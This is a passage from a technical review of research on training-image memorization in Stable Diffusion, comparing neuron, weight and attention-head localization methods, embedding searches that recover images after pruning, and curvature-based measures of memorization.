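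NeMo may also return large sets simply because it finds no concentrated trigger, whether or not the prompt is memorized. When the team ran it on 500 ordinary prompts, it correctly returned no neurons for 442 of them, but a median of 62 for the other 58. The template count is also sensitive to the settings. Raising the threshold by another standard deviation cut the median from 21 to 7, and using guidance during the search cut it to 6. The verbatim count only fell from 4 to 3 in both cases.

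Some neurons turned up for many prompts. Neuron 25 in the first value layer was listed for several verbatim prompts that produce pictures of people. Neuron 221 in the same layer was listed for several podcast covers according to the main text, but for prompts depicting people according to an appendix caption. Together, the two neurons account for 17% of the verbatim prompts. In the third value layer, neurons 507 and 517 affect several template prompts for iPhone cases.

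Most of the neurons for verbatim prompts lie in the first cross-attention layers of the down blocks, while deeper layers matter more for templates. The search order probably did not cause this concentration, because the pseudocode starts at the first layer. When neurons in two layers could each interrupt a copy, the search therefore drops those in the earlier layer.

A low median can hide prompts on which the method fails. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a later re-run on verbatim prompts, in which NeMo lowered similarity from 0.90 to 0.33. At least one of ten seeds still produced a copy for 20% of the images, compared with 98% before NeMo. The method works on most verbatim prompts, but less completely than the original median of 0.09 suggests.

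Switching off the neurons that NeMo found hardly changed ordinary images. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off up to 750 of the neurons it had found most often, about 13% of all neurons in the seven layers. Two standard measures of image quality varied only slightly, as they did when random neurons were switched off. The team also tested 500 ordinary prompts with up to 150 neurons off, and the cosine similarity between the attention layers' outputs and their normal outputs never fell below 0.98. They conclude that other neurons can compensate for the missing ones. A simpler reading is that the missing neurons contributed little to these outputs.

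### Weights that many prompts have in common

NeMo runs a separate search for each prompt. In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues looked for weights that matter for many memorized prompts at once. They worked mainly with the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has the same architecture as v1.4. Each U-Net block with cross-attention also has a small two-layer feed-forward network, which processes the features at each image location after cross-attention has added information from the text. Chavhan and colleagues removed weights only from the second layer of these networks.

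They adapted Wanda, a method that shrinks language models by deleting their least important weights. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and let $H_j(P)$ be the list of activations of input $j$ over a set $P$ of prompts. The importance of the weight is

$$S_{ij}(P) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|H_j(P)\|_2$$

Chavhan and colleagues score a weight highly if it is large and its input is very active, and they delete the highest-scoring weights rather than the lowest-scoring ones. A weight is selected if its score is in the top 1% for its output and higher than it is with an empty prompt. They pool the weights selected at the first few denoising steps and set them all to zero.

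The comparison with the empty prompt depends only on the input, because $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores and cancels. A weight meets the condition whenever its input $j$ is more active with the memorized prompts than with the empty prompt.

Chavhan and colleagues drew ten sets of ten prompts from Webster's 500 and selected weights for each set. They measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in either. The overlap stayed high throughout the run and was greatest in the early down blocks and in the up blocks. They conclude that memorized prompts share a common set of weights, which they call a "subspace".

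They then made ten pruned models, one for each set, and tested each model on the 490 prompts not used to prune it. All ten copied less than the original model, with similarity scores comparable to those from Wen and colleagues' method. Image quality on ordinary COCO captions stayed close to the original's. Given the same prompt and seed, the ten models also produced new images that resembled one another.

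The test on unused prompts is the best evidence for sharing, because ten prompts were enough to find weights that mattered for hundreds of others. But the test is less strict than it looks, because Webster's set contains families of template prompts with similar wording and pictures, and many of the unused prompts probably closely resembled some of the ten.

The overlap between selections is weaker evidence. The size of a weight does not depend on the prompt, so the largest weights will tend to score high for any prompt. Two sets of ordinary prompts would therefore probably overlap too, and it would be more useful to measure how much more the memorized sets overlap than ordinary ones. Chavhan and colleagues also report as a finding that every set selects less than 1% of the weights, but their rule guarantees this at each step.

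Chavhan and colleagues compare their pruned models with the unpruned model and with Wen and colleagues' method, but not with a model that has lost the same number of random weights, or of its largest weights. Without such a control, removing many large, active weights might disrupt copying regardless of which prompts were used to choose them. Hintersdorf and colleagues did test random neurons.

In a separate experiment, Chavhan and colleagues fine-tuned v1.5 on the Imagenette photographs, with 100 of them repeated 50 times each. A version of the attack from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al.) flagged 9 of the 100 images, and 8 of these were real copies. After pruning, the attack flagged none. Eight copies are too few to show much about the method's reliability, but the result shows that it can also work on recently memorized images. The team also found similar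 overlaps and less copying in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

Kowalczuk and colleagues re-ran this method on the verbatim prompts for v1.4. Similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.20, and no memorized image appeared with any of the ten seeds. On v2.0, similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.09, compared with 0.23 for NeMo. By this measure, pruning feed-forward weights prevents copying more completely than switching off NeMo's neurons, but it also removes far more of the network.

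### A few heads in the early layers

Each cross-attention layer in v1.4 has eight heads. Lian and colleagues looked for heads whose attention changes most when the model receives the prompt. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $A^c_{l,h}$ be its attention weights with the prompt and $A^u_{l,h}$ its weights with an empty prompt, each written as one long vector. Their *semantic-control score* is one minus the cosine similarity of the two:

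$$S_{l,h} = 1 - \frac{\langle A^c_{l,h}, A^u_{l,h}\rangle}{\|A^c_{l,h}\|_2\,\|A^u_{l,h}\|_2}$$

A score of 0 means that the prompt does not change where the head attends.

Lian and colleagues count a head as an outlier if its score exceeds the third quartile of the scores in its layer by more than 0.15 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. At the first denoising step, memorized images had many more outliers than ordinary images in the first four layers and about the same number in deeper layers. Most of these heads remained outliers for nearly the whole run.

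This result supports a difference between memorized and ordinary prompts, but it cannot show that only a few heads are involved. With eight heads per layer, the third quartile in the formula is the sixth-lowest score, so at most two heads in a layer can exceed it, however many respond strongly to the prompt.

Lian and colleagues then weakened heads in the first four layers by multiplying their outputs by a factor between 0 and 0.6. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads substantially reduced similarity to the training images, and more so at lower factors. Weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. Weakening three random heads reduced similarity moderately, which they attribute to sometimes picking high-scoring heads. With only eight heads, three random picks include at least one of the top three 82% of the time.

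They take this as evidence that the high-scoring heads directly cause the copying. The difference between the groups shows that copying depends much more on some heads than on others. But a head whose attention barely responds to the prompt probably contributes little to any prompt-dependent image, so the low-scoring heads are a weak comparison. Knowing how the same intervention affects images from ordinary prompts helps in interpreting the result.

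For that test, Lian and colleagues used a milder intervention than weakening the whole head. Let $H^c$ and $H^u$ be a head's outputs with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and let $R = H^c - H^u$. They subtract the part of $H^c$ that points along $R$:

$$\tilde H = H^c - \lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c, R\rangle}{\|R\|^2}\,R$$

They describe this as removing the part related to memorization while keeping other useful information. At their default of $\lambda = 1$, however, it removes nearly everything the prompt contributes to the head. Substituting $H^c = H^u + R$ gives

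$$\tilde H = H^u - \frac{\langle H^u, R\rangle}{\|R\|^2}\,R$$

which is the output with an empty prompt, minus its own component along $R$. The prompt now affects the head's output only through the direction of $R$. This may explain why the method preserves images slightly better than setting the heads to zero: the rest of the network still receives much of the signal it would get with no prompt. The two methods gave almost the same similarity on v1.4, 0.158 and 0.158, but the CLIP score was 0.259 with the projection and 0.248 with the heads at zero.

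On 500 ordinary COCO prompts, the projection left the CLIP score at 0.339 and hardly changed image quality, so the model can generate ordinary images without what the prompts contribute to these heads. On memorized prompts, the CLIP score fell from 0.301 to 0.259, which suggests that these heads carry more of the prompt's content when the prompt is memorized. This result supports the idea of concentration better than the count of outliers does.

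The table shows what happened when Lian and colleagues applied the projection to different groups of layers, always to the highest-scoring heads in each layer.

| Layers | v1.4: SSCD | v1.4: CLIP score | v2.0: SSCD | v2.0: CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 | 0.631 | 0.295 |
| 1–4 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
| 5–8 | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.398 | 0.267 |
| 9–12 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.617 | 0.259 |
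| 13–16 | 0.396 | 0.297 | 0.626 | 0.292 |
| 5–16 | 0.218 | 0.193 | 0.370 | 0.235 |
| All | 0.069 | 0.174 | 0.146 | 0.221 |

Per layer, the first four layers have by far the largest effect. Lian and colleagues suggest that these layers set the subject and layout of the image, which later layers only refine. They also note that a change in an early layer passes through more of the network, so it may affect the output more whatever that layer does. Intervening in the last twelve layers also reduced copying considerably, but the images matched their prompts much less well.

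The scores can also be used to detect memorization. Summing the highest scores in the first and fourth layers gave an AUC of 0.984 and a TPR of 0.781 at 1% FPR on v1.4, and an AUC of 0.962 and a TPR of 0.542 at the same FPR on v2.0.

Zhao and colleagues found less reason to target only a few heads. They ranked the heads in the down and middle blocks by how much attention each put on a trigger token, such as the end token, and by how narrowly it concentrated its attention. They then lowered the attention on trigger tokens in only the highest-ranked heads. For verbatim prompts on v1.4, this brought similarity down to about 0.3 at best, compared with about 0.1 when they lowered it in every head of those blocks. For template prompts, the number of heads made much less difference.

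The two results are compatible because the interventions differ. Zhao and colleagues reduce attention on certain tokens and leave the rest of the prompt's contribution in place, while Lian and colleagues remove nearly all of the prompt's contribution from the chosen heads. The two groups also rank the heads differently. Still, if a few heads caused all the copying and both rankings found them, changing only those heads should have worked about as well as changing every head.

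### How the three methods fit together

The methods remove different things and choose them in different ways.

| | NeMo's neurons | Feed-forward weights | Attention heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is removed | Single outputs of value layers | Single weights in the second feed-forward layer | The prompt's contribution to a head |
| Where | Value layers in the down and middle blocks | All 16 feed-forward networks | First four cross-attention layers |
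| How chosen | Unusual activation, then a check that the copying returns without the change | Large weight and active input, more active than with an empty prompt | Largest change in attention compared with an empty prompt |
| Chosen for | One prompt | A set of prompts | One prompt |
| Typical amount | 4 neurons for verbatim prompts, 21 for templates | About 1% of the weights | 3 heads per layer on v1.4 |

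Only NeMo uses a measure of copying to decide what to remove. The other two methods select parts by how they respond to the prompt, and the researchers test afterwards whether removing those parts stops the copying. These methods may therefore select parts that respond to memorized prompts but don't help produce the copy.

The number of weights removed also differs more than it seems to. Each value neuron in v1.4 has 768 incoming weights, so removing four neurons removes about 3,000 weights, while removing one percent of the weights in the second feed-forward layers removes about half a million.

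Every value neuron belongs to one head, so NeMo's neurons can be compared directly with Lian and colleagues' heads. Lian and colleagues report that their selected heads contain 61.4% of NeMo's neurons on average, and 77.1% of those in the first four layers, which they take as a sign that the two methods agree. The overlap shows some agreement, but three of the eight heads in a layer would contain 37.5% of its neurons by chance. Some overlap is also expected because both methods select parts that respond unusually to the prompt.

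The feed-forward results are harder to reconcile with NeMo. Chavhan and colleagues stopped the copying by pruning fully connected layers, but Hintersdorf and colleagues report no sign of memorization in the fully connected or convolutional layers, because the model still reproduced training images after they switched off many neurons there. The results may differ because the teams chose what to remove in different ways. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off a random half of a layer's neurons in the convolutional examples they show. Random removal also failed to stop the copying in the value layers, although they removed only a few neurons there, so a layer may contain parts the copying needs even if the copying survives random removal.

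The order of the layers suggests how all three methods can work on the same image. The value neurons bring the prompt's content into the heads, the heads pass it to the image features, and the feed-forward layers process those features. Interrupting this sequence at any point could prevent the copy. If so, preventing the copy at one point does not show that the image is stored there.

Hintersdorf and colleagues write that single neurons are responsible for memorizing particular images, but they also say that these neurons trigger the replication while other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out. Switching the neurons off interrupts the process that produces the copy.

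Their results support this more careful description. The latent of a 512×512 image has 16,384 numbers, far more than the 768 weights of a single value neuron. A neuron that affects several pictures of people is also more likely to help select or start a copy than to contain any one of them. The lists that NeMo returns depend on the prompt, so they can only show how that prompt leads to the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues later recovered most of the images from pruned models by using other text embeddings, and found that NeMo and the Wanda-based method select weights in different layers.

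## Is a memorized image stored in one place?

Switching off a few neurons can stop Stable Diffusion from copying an image when it receives the memorized prompt. Either the image has gone from the weights, or the prompt simply no longer leads to it. Researchers who call memorization "local" may be making any of three claims:

- The *trigger* is local: only a small region of the possible text inputs produces the image.
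- The *pathway* is local: whatever text input starts the copying, it works through the same few units.
- The *content* is local: the information that sets this image apart from others sits in a small set of weights.

One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a memorized image could be stored in a single block of the U-Net that many pathways reach, or it could be spread over the whole network while one particular prompt reaches it through four neurons.

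Kowalczuk and colleagues dispute all three claims in a later paper. Hintersdorf and his four co-authors on NeMo also worked on it, so it partly revises their own conclusions. Its main experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 112 images that the model copies verbatim.

### Recovering images from pruned models

NeMo and the Wanda-based method both choose what to remove by running memorized prompts through the model. To test whether the image survives pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues keep the pruned weights fixed and search for a different text embedding that still produces it. The search starts from the memorized prompt's embedding and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the model's ordinary training loss on the known training image. The resulting embedding need not correspond to any words. Because the weights are fixed, any information about the image that the embedding does not supply must come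 from them.

The table shows the results after 50 search steps. An image counts as replicable if at least one of ten seeds gives an SSCD score above 0.7. The tests on v2.0 used 32 images.

| Model | SSCD before search | Share replicable before | SSCD after search | Share replicable after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1.4 after NeMo | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| v1.4 after Wanda | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
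| v1.4, images it had not memorized | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| v2.0 after NeMo | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| v2.0 after Wanda | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

After NeMo, a single search step brought back 73% of the images. Recovery took longer after Wanda, with 18% back after ten steps and 49% after 25. The recovered images were again almost the same from every seed, as they are with a memorized prompt.

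Removing more neurons with NeMo did not prevent the memorized images from being recovered. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran five rounds, each time searching for new embeddings and then switching off the neurons NeMo found for them. Each round stopped most of the targeted embeddings from working, but the next search still recovered at least 99% of the images. In some later cases, NeMo no longer detected any memorization even though the embedding still produced the copy.

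Pruning more weights with Wanda reduced the share of recovered images, from 73% with 1% of the weights pruned to 32% with 3%, 8% with 5% and 1% with 10%. But image quality also worsened. FID, a standard measure for which lower is better, rose from 16.9 to 37.3 between the lightest and the heaviest pruning. Images generated from paraphrases of the memorized captions also matched their text less well. The heavy pruning may have removed the memorized images or damaged the model's ability to draw anything like them. Running a long search on the same pruned model for images it never memorized would help to distinguish these explanations.

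Pruning may still be useful against ordinary users, despite the recovered images. Kowalczuk and colleagues also adapted an existing attack that searches for written prompts, and it recovered no memorized images from the pruned models. The attack may have missed prompts that work, since searching over words is harder than adjusting numbers freely.

### Could the embedding supply the picture?

One objection to this test is that the search might encode the picture in the text embedding and use the model only to decode it. A text embedding for v1.4 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, while the latent of the finished image has 16,384, so the search can adjust about 3.6 numbers for every number it needs to reproduce.

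Kowalczuk and colleagues raise this objection themselves and show that it is partly right. When they ran the search for 1,000 steps on 100 ordinary photographs from COCO, all 100 scored above 0.7. So finding an embedding that produces an image is not evidence that the model memorized it.

Their case rests instead on how quickly the search succeeds. It needed about ten steps for memorized images and about 500 for ordinary photographs. They also tried pictures that the model itself had generated from ordinary captions, which took about 200. This is a good control, because the model can plainly draw these pictures, and the search still needed some twenty times as many steps as for a memorized image. They set the limit at 50 steps because memorized images reliably appear by then and others almost never do. (They report the share of ordinary images replicable at that point as 0.00 in one table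 and 0.02 in another.)

They also tried limiting the length of the embedding vector, because the search made it much longer for ordinary photographs. Under the strictest limit, ordinary photographs took 10,000 steps, while 50 steps were still enough for memorized images, even after pruning. The limit makes the gap much wider, but it is still a difference of degree.

The similarity scores are less clear-cut than the counts. Fifty steps raised the score of ordinary images from 0.17 to 0.48, so the search itself creates considerable resemblance. After Wanda, the score for memorized images rose from 0.20 to 0.76. SSCD scores can't simply be subtracted, but the rise for images the model had never memorized was more than half as large. The Wanda result therefore depends on when the search stops. At 150 steps, 91% of the memorized images were replicable, but so were 25% of the ordinary ones.

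The NeMo result is much harder to explain this way, because a single step brought back most of the memorized images but had no measurable effect on ordinary images.

The ordinary images appear to come from the unpruned model, since the table lists that model's quality score beside them. Testing them in each pruned model would have been better. I expect pruning to make arbitrary images harder to reach, which would strengthen the case that the weights still hold the memorized ones, but this needs checking.

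Template memorization shows another limit of the method. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared only the foregrounds of the generated and training images, because a template copies only part of a picture. By that measure, the original prompts replicated 14% of template images before any pruning. NeMo lowered this to zero, and the search then raised it to 35%. So for templates, the search not only undoes the pruning but also pushes the output closer to one specific training image than the original prompt did.

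For verbatim copies, there is good evidence that v1.4 still has information about the image after pruning that it lacks about ordinary images. This rules out NeMo's neurons as the only place the content is stored, and makes it unlikely that the content is stored only in the 1% of feed-forward weights that Wanda removes. It could still be stored in one place elsewhere in the network.

### Scattered triggers

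Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether the trigger is local by running 100 searches for one memorized image, each from a random embedding. After 50 steps, all of them produced the image with a score clearly above 0.7. Searches from the embeddings of 100 ordinary prompts had the same outcome.

The successful embeddings were spread out. Almost all stayed close to where they started, and on average they ended up farther apart than their starting points. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that embeddings from virtually anywhere in the space can trigger a memorized image.

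That is true of the embeddings as whole vectors, but they may still have something in common. Suppose that copying requires one particular change $v$, and the search adds it to every starting point. Two embeddings $a$ and $b$ then become $a+v$ and $b+v$, and the distance between them stays the same:

$$\|(a+v)-(b+v)\| = \|a-b\|$$

The 100 resulting embeddings would be scattered, even though each contained the same trigger. The measured distances between them grew, so the changes cannot all have been identical, but they could share a large component. Averaging the 100 changes and adding the average to a new embedding would test this. If the memorized image appeared, the trigger would be a direction in the embedding space rather than a region.

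The scattered embeddings also reveal little about written prompts, because they do not correspond to any. With prompts that people type, copying seems to depend on fairly specific things, such as a few trigger words or, in Kim and No's experiments, the padding after the prompt. Even so, the exact wording is not always necessary. Kowalczuk and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase the memorized prompts for another experiment, and for seven of them they could not get a valid paraphrase that avoided the memorized image.

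### Different activations for the same image

Kowalczuk and colleagues gave the model the same starting noise with each of the 100 embeddings and measured how far apart the activations were at the first denoising step. They compared this spread with that from 100 prompts that each produce a different memorized image. The activations varied about as much in both groups, in the layers that NeMo searches and in those that Wanda prunes, though in the Wanda layers the spread was slightly smaller for the single image. If all triggers for an image worked through the same few units, one might expect the 100 embeddings to produce more similar activations.

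For NeMo's layers, this result adds almost nothing to the scattered embeddings. A value layer multiplies the text embedding by a fixed matrix and does not use the image features at all. If $y_a$ and $y_b$ are two embeddings, their values differ by

$$V_a - V_b = (y_a - y_b)\,W_V$$

Embeddings that are far apart generally produce values that are also far apart, wherever the image is stored. The layers that Wanda prunes are more informative because they process image features after the text has influenced them. The spread in those layers is slightly smaller, as one would expect if the triggers had begun to converge.

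Measurements in the other layers of the U-Net suggest the same thing. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that prompts for different images produced much more varied activations in layers that work directly on image features, and that this variation increased deeper in the network. They consider this expected because different pictures need different activations. By the same reasoning, triggers for one picture should become relatively similar in those layers, which would be some evidence of a shared pathway. They still conclude that no layer shows locality.

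Distance over a whole layer can also miss similarity confined to a few units. If two runs agree exactly on ten of 1,280 units and differ by a typical amount on the rest, their squared distance would be less than 1% smaller than that of two unrelated runs, even if those ten units produced the entire effect. Because the measurement covers only the first step, it would also miss pathways that merge later.

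### Different weights for the same image

In the remaining comparison, Kowalczuk and colleagues run NeMo and Wanda separately on each of the 100 embeddings to see whether they select the same weights. They measure agreement as Chavhan and colleagues did, dividing the number of weights in both selections by the number in at least one.

For Wanda, the average agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the rest. Kowalczuk and colleagues call this overlap limited and take it as evidence that nobody can pinpoint the weights responsible for one image.

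An agreement of 0.6 is low compared with complete overlap but much higher than chance. Two selections of the same size with this agreement share three quarters of their weights. Two random selections of 1% of a layer would have an agreement of about 0.005.

NeMo's high agreement values are partly an artefact. Kowalczuk and colleagues count it as perfect agreement when NeMo selects nothing in a layer for either embedding. They point out that this explains the high agreement in three of the seven layers, where NeMo never selected anything. Pairs of empty selections may also raise the average in the other layers, including the first.

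Prompts for different images gave about the same agreement as the 100 embeddings for one image, which is a more serious problem for locality. The methods therefore select little that is specific to the image. This is consistent with Chavhan and colleagues' claim that memorized images share a set of weights, but Wanda's bias toward large weights could also produce it. In either case, low agreement would show that these methods fail to find an image's content, but the content could still have a location.

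Kowalczuk and colleagues also report that the two methods locate memorization in different places. NeMo selects weights in four of the seven layers it searches, while Wanda selects weights in every layer it searches. This difference is weak evidence about where memorization lies. NeMo searches value layers and Wanda searches feed-forward layers, so they could not select the same weights. Wanda also takes the highest-scoring weights within each layer, which makes it likely to find some in every layer.

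Another of their results is mild evidence for locality. When they pruned with Wanda separately for each prompt, the search recovered 46% of the verbatim images, compared with 73% after they pruned once using all 500 prompts. Both versions nominally removed the top 1% of weights. Weights chosen for one image therefore seem to matter somewhat more for recovering that image than weights chosen for memorized images in general.

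### Fine-tuning the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that if a memorized image is spread over the model, removing it should require changing the whole model. They used the search to collect many embeddings that trigger each image, then fine-tuned all the weights so that these embeddings would produce substitute pictures with similar content but different details. They also trained on ordinary images and captions to preserve the model's general ability.

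After five passes over the memorized images, a new search recovered only 2% of them. FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, but two measures built to predict which pictures people prefer showed some loss of quality. One more pass of fine-tuning, on 80,000 ordinary images, reversed most of that loss, and 3% of the memorized images were still replicable. On v2.0, the same method left 6% replicable.

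The removal looks less complete with a longer search. A 100-step search from random embeddings recovered 29% of the memorized images from the fine-tuned v1.4. In the original model, 100 steps produced copies of 8% of ordinary images, though those searches began from the images' captions. Some trace of the memorized images may therefore remain. Training against embeddings from longer searches reduced the recovery rate from 29% to 5%.

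The table compares the different attempts at removal. ESD and Concept Ablation fine-tune a model to remove whole concepts, such as an artistic style, while SISS fine-tunes it to remove chosen training images.

| Method | What it changes | What it is trained or selected on | Share replicable after search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeMo | A few value neurons | Original prompt | 0.99 |
| NeMo, five rounds | More value neurons | Original prompt, then new embeddings | 0.99 |
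| Wanda | 1% of certain feed-forward weights | Original prompts | 0.72 |
| ESD | Weights, by fine-tuning | Original prompts | 0.98 |
| Concept Ablation | Weights, by fine-tuning | Original prompts and paraphrases | 0.97 |
| SISS | The whole U-Net | The image and close variants | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning by Kowalczuk and colleagues | The whole U-Net | Many embeddings per image | 0.02 |

These results do not show that removing a memorized image requires changing the whole network. Fine-tuning every weight would also remove an image stored in a single block, because that block would change along with the rest. The successful method also differs from pruning in both changing all the weights and training against many triggers. SISS changes the whole U-Net too, but it left 39% of the images replicable, so changing every weight is not enough alone. Using many triggers may matter just as much. A fairer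 test of location would use the same embeddings and the same substitute images but update only one block.

Kowalczuk and colleagues offer another experiment as evidence for global changes. They repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and adds a restricted correction to each chosen layer:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The correction is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so its rank is low, here at most 128. It can therefore respond to at most 128 independent directions in the layer's input. One version applied the correction to all fully connected layers, and a second also applied it to the convolutional layers. After 50 passes, the search could still recover memorized images.

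But LoRA changed layers throughout the network and was limited only in the kind of change it could make to each. Its failure suggests that removing 112 images takes more complicated changes than rank 128 allows, or different training settings. It doesn't show whether those changes have to cover many layers.

A less prominent control by Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguishes the trigger from the content more clearly. They fine-tuned only on ordinary images, without the substitute pictures. After 50 passes, the original prompts could produce only 21% of the memorized images, but the search still recovered 91%. The link from prompt to image weakened much faster than the image itself disappeared, even though nobody had selected any weights for removal.

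### What remains of the case for locality

Most of the evidence for locality concerns the pathway from the original prompt, and the recovered images do not contradict it. Hintersdorf and colleagues' more careful description is that NeMo's neurons trigger the replication. If that is all they do, an embedding that avoids the removed neurons should still be able to start the copying, and the later search found such embeddings. Their stronger claim, that single neurons are responsible for memorizing particular images, fails if it means that those neurons store the images' content.

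The same applies to Lian and colleagues, whose 2026 title claims that memorization "lives in" a few attention heads. For original prompts on v1.4, the pathway looks narrow. Suppressing two heads in each of the first four layers, or eight of the model's 128 cross-attention heads, lowered similarity from 0.51 to 0.17, and suppressing four per layer lowered it only to 0.15. How deep the suppression must go differs between models. Suppressing heads in just the first two layers lowered similarity to 0.37 on v1.4. On v2.0, it only fell from 0.63 to 0.60, and adding the third and fourth layers lowered it to 0.27.

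Lian and colleagues also fine-tuned v1.4 on 2,500 COCO images until it memorized them, and their way of choosing heads worked there too, so the pattern is not limited to the prompts Webster collected. But they do not discuss the recovered images, and they test with prompts, not embeddings found by search. Because their method picks heads anew for each text input, it might adapt to a new embedding better than a fixed set of pruned neurons does. Running the embedding search against their method would directly test whether different triggers share a pathway through the early heads.

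The pathway may vary even among ordinary prompts. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their attention maps that no fixed rule for redistributing attention works for every example and type of memorization. For instance, weakening attention on the end token may help with a verbatim copy but be counterproductive with a template.

Kowalczuk and colleagues were less cautious about the case against locality in the later version of their paper. In the October 2025 version, they wrote that they did not claim to definitively rule out every form of locality, and stressed how hard it is to identify the weights that drive memorization. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, they removed that sentence and wrote that they found no evidence for locality in the embedding space, activations or weights. They still acknowledged that self-attention or convolutional layers might show signs of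 it.

Their explanation for why there are so many triggers is also compatible with a shared pathway. Citing other researchers' finding that memorized images produce characteristic "spiky" activations, they suggest that a text input need not be exact as long as it steers the model into the memorized internal state. They add that pruning closes only one route to that state. If this is right, the many routes meet somewhere in the network, and memorization would be local in that sense, which none of their experiments tests.

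### How to separate a shared pathway from distributed storage

Even if removing one part of a model stops every trigger from producing a memorized image, the image could be stored elsewhere, because that part might only be needed to retrieve it. Distinguishing storage from retrieval requires a model that never learned the image. One could fine-tune two copies of a trained model on the same data, but add many repeats of one image to the first copy's data. Any information about that image that only the first copy has must lie in the difference between the two copies' weights.

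One could then exchange one block of weights at a time, in both directions, and run the same short search after each exchange. The possible results have different meanings:

| Block from the clean copy placed in the memorizing copy | Same block from the memorizing copy placed in the clean copy | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image becomes hard to recover | Image becomes easy to recover | The block holds the content |
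| Image becomes hard to recover | Image stays hard to recover | The block is part of a shared pathway, or holds only part of the content |
| Image stays easy to recover | Image becomes easy to recover | Several blocks each hold enough of the content |
| Image stays easy to recover | Image stays hard to recover | The block is not essential, and the content lies elsewhere or is spread out |

If no single block made the image recoverable in the clean copy, but gradually adding more blocks did, that would be direct evidence for distributed storage. A third copy, fine-tuned without the image and in a different random order, would show how much damage comes from combining blocks that were not trained together. The results might still not apply to images that v1.4 was trained on repeatedly in its original training, because an image learned in a short fine-tuning run may be stored in a different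 place.

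## Sharp peaks in the learned probability landscape

Some researchers prune a network's weights to look for a memorized image in them. Others study the function the weights compute. This function gives the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images, so researchers can use it to examine the density's shape around a memorized image.

If a prompt leads to the same picture from nearly every seed, the model's probability density for that prompt must have a narrow peak, where one latent is very probable and almost everything near it is much less probable. A prompt such as "a dog on grass" allows many pictures. Changing the dog's pose or the colour of the grass gives another probable latent, so the density is broad in those directions, though it stays narrow in the many directions that would only spoil the picture.

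### Measuring how narrow a peak is

The Hessian of the log density, its matrix of second derivatives, describes how the log density bends around a point. Each eigenvalue is the second derivative along one direction. The log density bends downward at a peak, so the eigenvalues there are negative, and a narrower peak has eigenvalues of larger magnitude. Below, *curvature* means the eigenvalue with its sign reversed, so a narrow peak has high curvature.

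A Gaussian with variance $v$ in some direction has curvature $1/v$ in that direction. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ widens the Gaussian and lowers the curvature to $1/(v+\sigma^2)$. The table compares a direction in which images vary freely with one in which they hardly vary.

| Noise variance | Curvature where $v = 1$ | Curvature where $v = 0.0001$ | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
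| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With noise of variance 1, the narrow direction is only twice as sharp as the broad one, although its variance without noise is 10,000 times smaller. This difference in sharpness grows as the noise decreases.

Curvature also measures how certain the model is about the finished image. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, restate a known formula for this. With the shrinking factor dropped, it reads

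$$\text{Cov}[x_0 \mid x] = \sigma^2 I + \sigma^4 H(x)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and the left side is the remaining uncertainty about the clean latent $x_0$ once the noisy latent $x$ is known. If there is no uncertainty left in some direction, the curvature there reaches its maximum of $1/\sigma^2$. If the uncertainty is larger than the noise, for instance because $x$ lies halfway between two very different candidates, the eigenvalue becomes positive. A memorized prompt leaves few rival candidates, so it should produce fewer positive eigenvalues.

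Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on small models in which they had planted the memorized data. They trained a two-dimensional model on 3,000 points, 5% from a tiny cluster and 95% from a broad one. Only samples from the tiny cluster were near-copies of training points, and the memorized sample they tracked had large negative eigenvalues from the middle of sampling onward. They also trained a model of handwritten digits on many different 3s and a single 9 repeated 100 times. The 9 had more and larger negative eigenvalues than the 3s, even at the first sampling step.

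In Stable Diffusion v1.4, they compared prompts that produce exact copies, partial copies and ordinary images. Stronger memorization went with fewer non-negative eigenvalues at the first step, as the formula suggests. They had trained the small models with an extra loss term that makes the second derivatives more accurate, but they used Stable Diffusion without modifying it. Its eigenvalues describe how the network's output changes, which may differ from the true curvature of a density.

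### Estimating sharpness from the score

Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 entries, so computing every eigenvalue is very slow. Jeon and colleagues use their sum instead, which equals the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries). They estimate it from the length of the score $s$, using the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s(x)\|^2\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{tr}\,H(x)\big]$$

The Gaussian case shows why this holds. In one direction with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the score is $-(x-\mu)/v$. Its square averages $v/v^2 = 1/v$, which is the curvature. Summing over directions gives the identity, which also holds for other densities that fall off suitably at large distances.

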